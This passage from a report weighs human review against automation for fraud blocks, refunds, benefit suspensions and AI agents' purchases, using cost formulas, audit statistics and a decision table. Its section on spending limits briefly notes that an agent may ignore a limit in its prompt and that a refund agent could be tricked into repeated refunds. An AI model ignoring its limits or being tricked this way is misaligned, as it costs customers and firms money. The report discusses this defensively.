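Without a review, the bank chooses the cheaper of approving, which costs pL on average, and blocking, which costs (1 − p)C. With a review, mistakes cost pmL + (1 − p)wC. The bank should therefore review the payment if

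min(pL, (1 − p)C) − [pmL + (1 − p)wC] > r

For the €200 coat, with C at €10 and a review costing €2, a perfect reviewer was worth using when the probability of fraud was between 1% and 80%. If she instead catches 85% of frauds and wrongly blocks 3% of honest payments, as Zeimarani and colleagues assumed for account takeovers, the range shrinks to between 1.4% and 19%. Above 19%, the review and the frauds she misses together cost more than she saves by releasing honest payments, so blocking automatically costs the bank less.

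Adding the customer's own €40 to C changes the range to 2% to 59%. If more cases qualify than the analysts have time to review, they should start with those where a review saves the most per minute.

Reviewers' time is already scarce. Sharma cites an industry estimate that financial crime teams spend about 27% of their working hours on false alarms. A model's uncertainty therefore doesn't justify a review unless the reviewer is good at the task and a mistake would be serious enough to warrant the time.

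### Random audits

The routing rule depends on reliable fraud probabilities, which a bank can check by having an analyst investigate a random sample of automated decisions. The software should give every decision the same chance of being selected, whatever its score. The analyst should also phone people whose payments were blocked.

The number of audits a bank needs depends on how low an error rate it wants to establish. If it finds no mistakes in n audits, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below α once

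(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

That takes 149 audits for a limit of 2%, but 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Each mistake the analysts find raises the number of audits required. Ordinary bank transfers are so rarely fraudulent that a few hundred audits provide almost no evidence about whether the bank can safely approve them automatically.

### When may software act alone?

In August 2026, Deng published a framework that uses such audits to decide when software may act on a model's confidence. Even if a model gives a payment a very low fraud score, the bank lets the software approve it only if recent audits of payments with similarly low scores support automatic approval.

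Under the rule described earlier, the estimated error rate plus an allowance for old evidence must stay below a limit, such as 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. For each possible threshold, Deng uses a cautious estimate, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the audited cases.

On the first test day in one dataset, the evidence was 6,643 audits of payments scoring 0.0373 or less. Of these payments, 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent, and the calculated upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.9%. The software could therefore approve payments with such scores, which made up 2,777 of the day's 3,267. Analysts had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones, a total of 798 reviews. The true labels later showed that 1.5% of the automatically approved payments were fraudulent.

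The main tests used 334,125 online payments, 140,021 European card payments and 13,123 blockchain transactions. Deng simulated the audits and the delays before outcomes became known, and didn't observe any real analysts.

More auditing reduced the total workload only up to a point. With a three-day delay, the share of online payments that needed a person was 27.0% when the bank audited 5% of cases, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. The bank needs enough audits to gather evidence for automating decisions, but too many use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

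Longer delays before outcomes became known reduced automation. For card payments with a 10% audit rate, the evidence was good enough to authorise automation 25.4% of the time with no delay, but only 2.9% of the time with a seven-hour delay. Delays at a real bank are often much longer than those in the tests. Allowing for a rise in the error rate reduced automation even more. For online payments, the share of cases automated fell from 84.4% with a stable error rate to 5.4% if the bank assumed that the rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted limit.

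Average workload can also be misleading. Analysts had to review 46% of card payments on average, but all of them in the busiest 5% of periods. At a bank with a million payments a day, even the 24% average for online payments would mean 240,000 daily reviews. A large bank could audit a much smaller share and still gather thousands of cases, but Deng didn't test rates below 5%.

The framework never allowed online or card payments to be blocked automatically, because Deng required at least 95% of blocked cases to be fraudulent and only the blockchain data met that standard. For the coat, the standard would make sense only if a wrong block cost about €3,800, or 19 times as much as a missed fraud. Such a strict standard suits a long account freeze much better than a declined card payment.

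Deng's separation of confidence from permission is useful even if a bank chooses different limits. Under it, a high score alone can't justify an automatic decision, and managers have a reason to withdraw permission when the evidence gets too old. But the bank still has to guess how fast fraud might change, and a limit on the number of mistakes doesn't limit the money lost. In the card data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

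### Spending limits on AI agents

A spending limit caps the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake nobody foresaw. The customer or firm sets a maximum, the payment software checks each tool call against it, and anything above it waits for approval. The check has to be in the payment software because an agent may ignore a limit in its prompt.

An agent that spends money needs a daily or monthly limit as well as a limit per purchase. With only a €100 limit per purchase, it could spend €900 in nine payments without a person's approval. Limits on payees and types of purchase also help, because €900 spent on an airline ticket is easier to recover than €900 spent on gift cards. A shop's refund agent should have a limit on total refunds across all customers. Otherwise, someone who finds a way to trick it into refunding €80 could repeat the trick from 1,000 accounts and take €80,000.

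An agent can still waste everything it is allowed to spend, so the right limit is an amount the customer could afford to lose.

### Stopping the whole system

An automated system may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone corrects it. Stopping the whole system requires a measure of errors, an error level that triggers the stop, a person with the authority to restart it, and a plan for the cases that arrive while it is stopped.

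A shop that audits 100 of its chatbot's refund refusals every day, and normally finds that two are wrong, could stop automatic refusals whenever it finds seven or more. If the error rate stayed at 2%, this would happen by chance about once in eight months. If a software update raised the error rate to 10%, the shop would have an 88% chance of stopping the system on the first day. Employees could then handle refusals until somebody fixed the fault.

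This works for refunds because an employee can check the order the same day. A bank that waited for confirmed fraud would stop its model far too late, so it must also watch for earlier signs, such as a jump in blocked payments or customer calls. These could mean that the model is faulty or that fraud is really rising, and switching off all checks during a wave of fraud would be disastrous. The bank should instead return to an earlier model or a few simple rules while analysts find the cause. HMRC had no such trigger for Child Benefit.

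### Six decisions

The table applies the five factors to six decisions. The arrangements in the last column are this report's judgements, not findings from a study.

| Decision | Harm if wrong, and can it be undone? | Can it wait? | What could a person add? | Who pays first? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined card payment | Usually small; another card often works | Seconds | Little, unless the customer confirms the payment | Customer and shop | Automate, with instant confirmation by the customer and random audits |
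| Frozen salary account | Large; releasing the money doesn't undo missed rent | The freeze can't wait, but lifting it shouldn't either | A lot, from documents and a call | Customer | Freeze automatically, with review by an analyst within hours |
| Suspended benefit | Very large for a poor family; arrears repair only part of it | Usually weeks | A lot, from the claimant and other records | Claimant | Contact the claimant, then have a person decide before stopping payment |
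| Refused refund | Usually moderate; easy to repay | A day or two | Often the correct order details | Customer | Automate clear cases, with a simple appeal and random audits |
| Changed account address | Large if a thief made the request; hard to undo once he has used it | Usually a day or two | Little, unless the old contact details raise a doubt | Customer or bank | Hold and notify the customer, with review if anything conflicts |
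| Assistant's €900 purchase | Up to €900; depends on the refund terms | Usually minutes or hours | The customer knows what she wants | Customer | Ask the customer before paying |

Automatic card declines are hardest to defend when the customer is abroad with only one card and may be unable to pay for a hotel. An analyst can't review every payment at a till, but the customer can confirm on her phone that the payment is hers. This won't stop a scam that tricks her into making the payment herself, and it fails if a thief has her phone as well as her card. After a second decline in a row, the bank should therefore connect her to someone who can check her identity and allow the next payment.

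Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cutting off an honest customer costs €1,000 and leaving a thief in control costs €3,000. With the same reviewer as for the coat and a €20 review, a review is worthwhile under the routing rule unless the probability of fraud is above about 67%. Even a small bank that doubts it can afford analysts at night and on weekends may therefore have reason to pay for them. Customers should be able to appeal even when the probability is above 67%. If no analyst is available, the bank could still allow payments to a customer's long-standing landlord, since a thief gains nothing from paying her rent.

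Reviewing benefit suspensions before they take effect costs taxpayers money, because families who have left the country may ignore the agency's letters while the payments continue. In the Child Benefit case, however, four more weeks of payments would have cost less than 3% of the estimated savings. If a claimant doesn't reply, an official can check other records and then stop the payment. The argument for reviewing first would be weaker for a large one-off grant that the agency couldn't recover.

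If a shop corrects wrongly refused refunds only on appeal, some customers will give up. Suppose its chatbot refuses 1,000 refunds of €80 each, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If 20 of those customers appeal successfully, the other 30 lose €2,400 in total. Having an employee check every refusal first, at €2.50 each, would cost about the same, €2,500. If 10% of refusals were wrong and the same share of customers appealed successfully, the rest would lose €4,800, and checking first would clearly be worthwhile. The shop keeps the money these customers lose, so it shouldn't be the only one to judge whether its error rate is low enough.

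A message to the old address can be dangerous if the customer has just left an abusive partner who still lives there. The bank should never include the new address in the message, and should let her privately tell a trained employee, who can check her identity another way, that her old contact details are unsafe. A thief could tell the same story, so the bank should limit large transfers and new cards for a few days.

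Asking before every purchase would remove much of the benefit of an assistant, and a cheap ticket may sell out while the customer is in a meeting. She could instead sign a narrow permission in advance that fixes the route, date, refund terms and maximum price. This is reasonable for a concert ticket or flight she has already decided to buy. If she has only asked for "somewhere nice in May", the assistant should check with her before booking, because only she can judge whether its choice suits her, and one question could prevent a €900 mistake.
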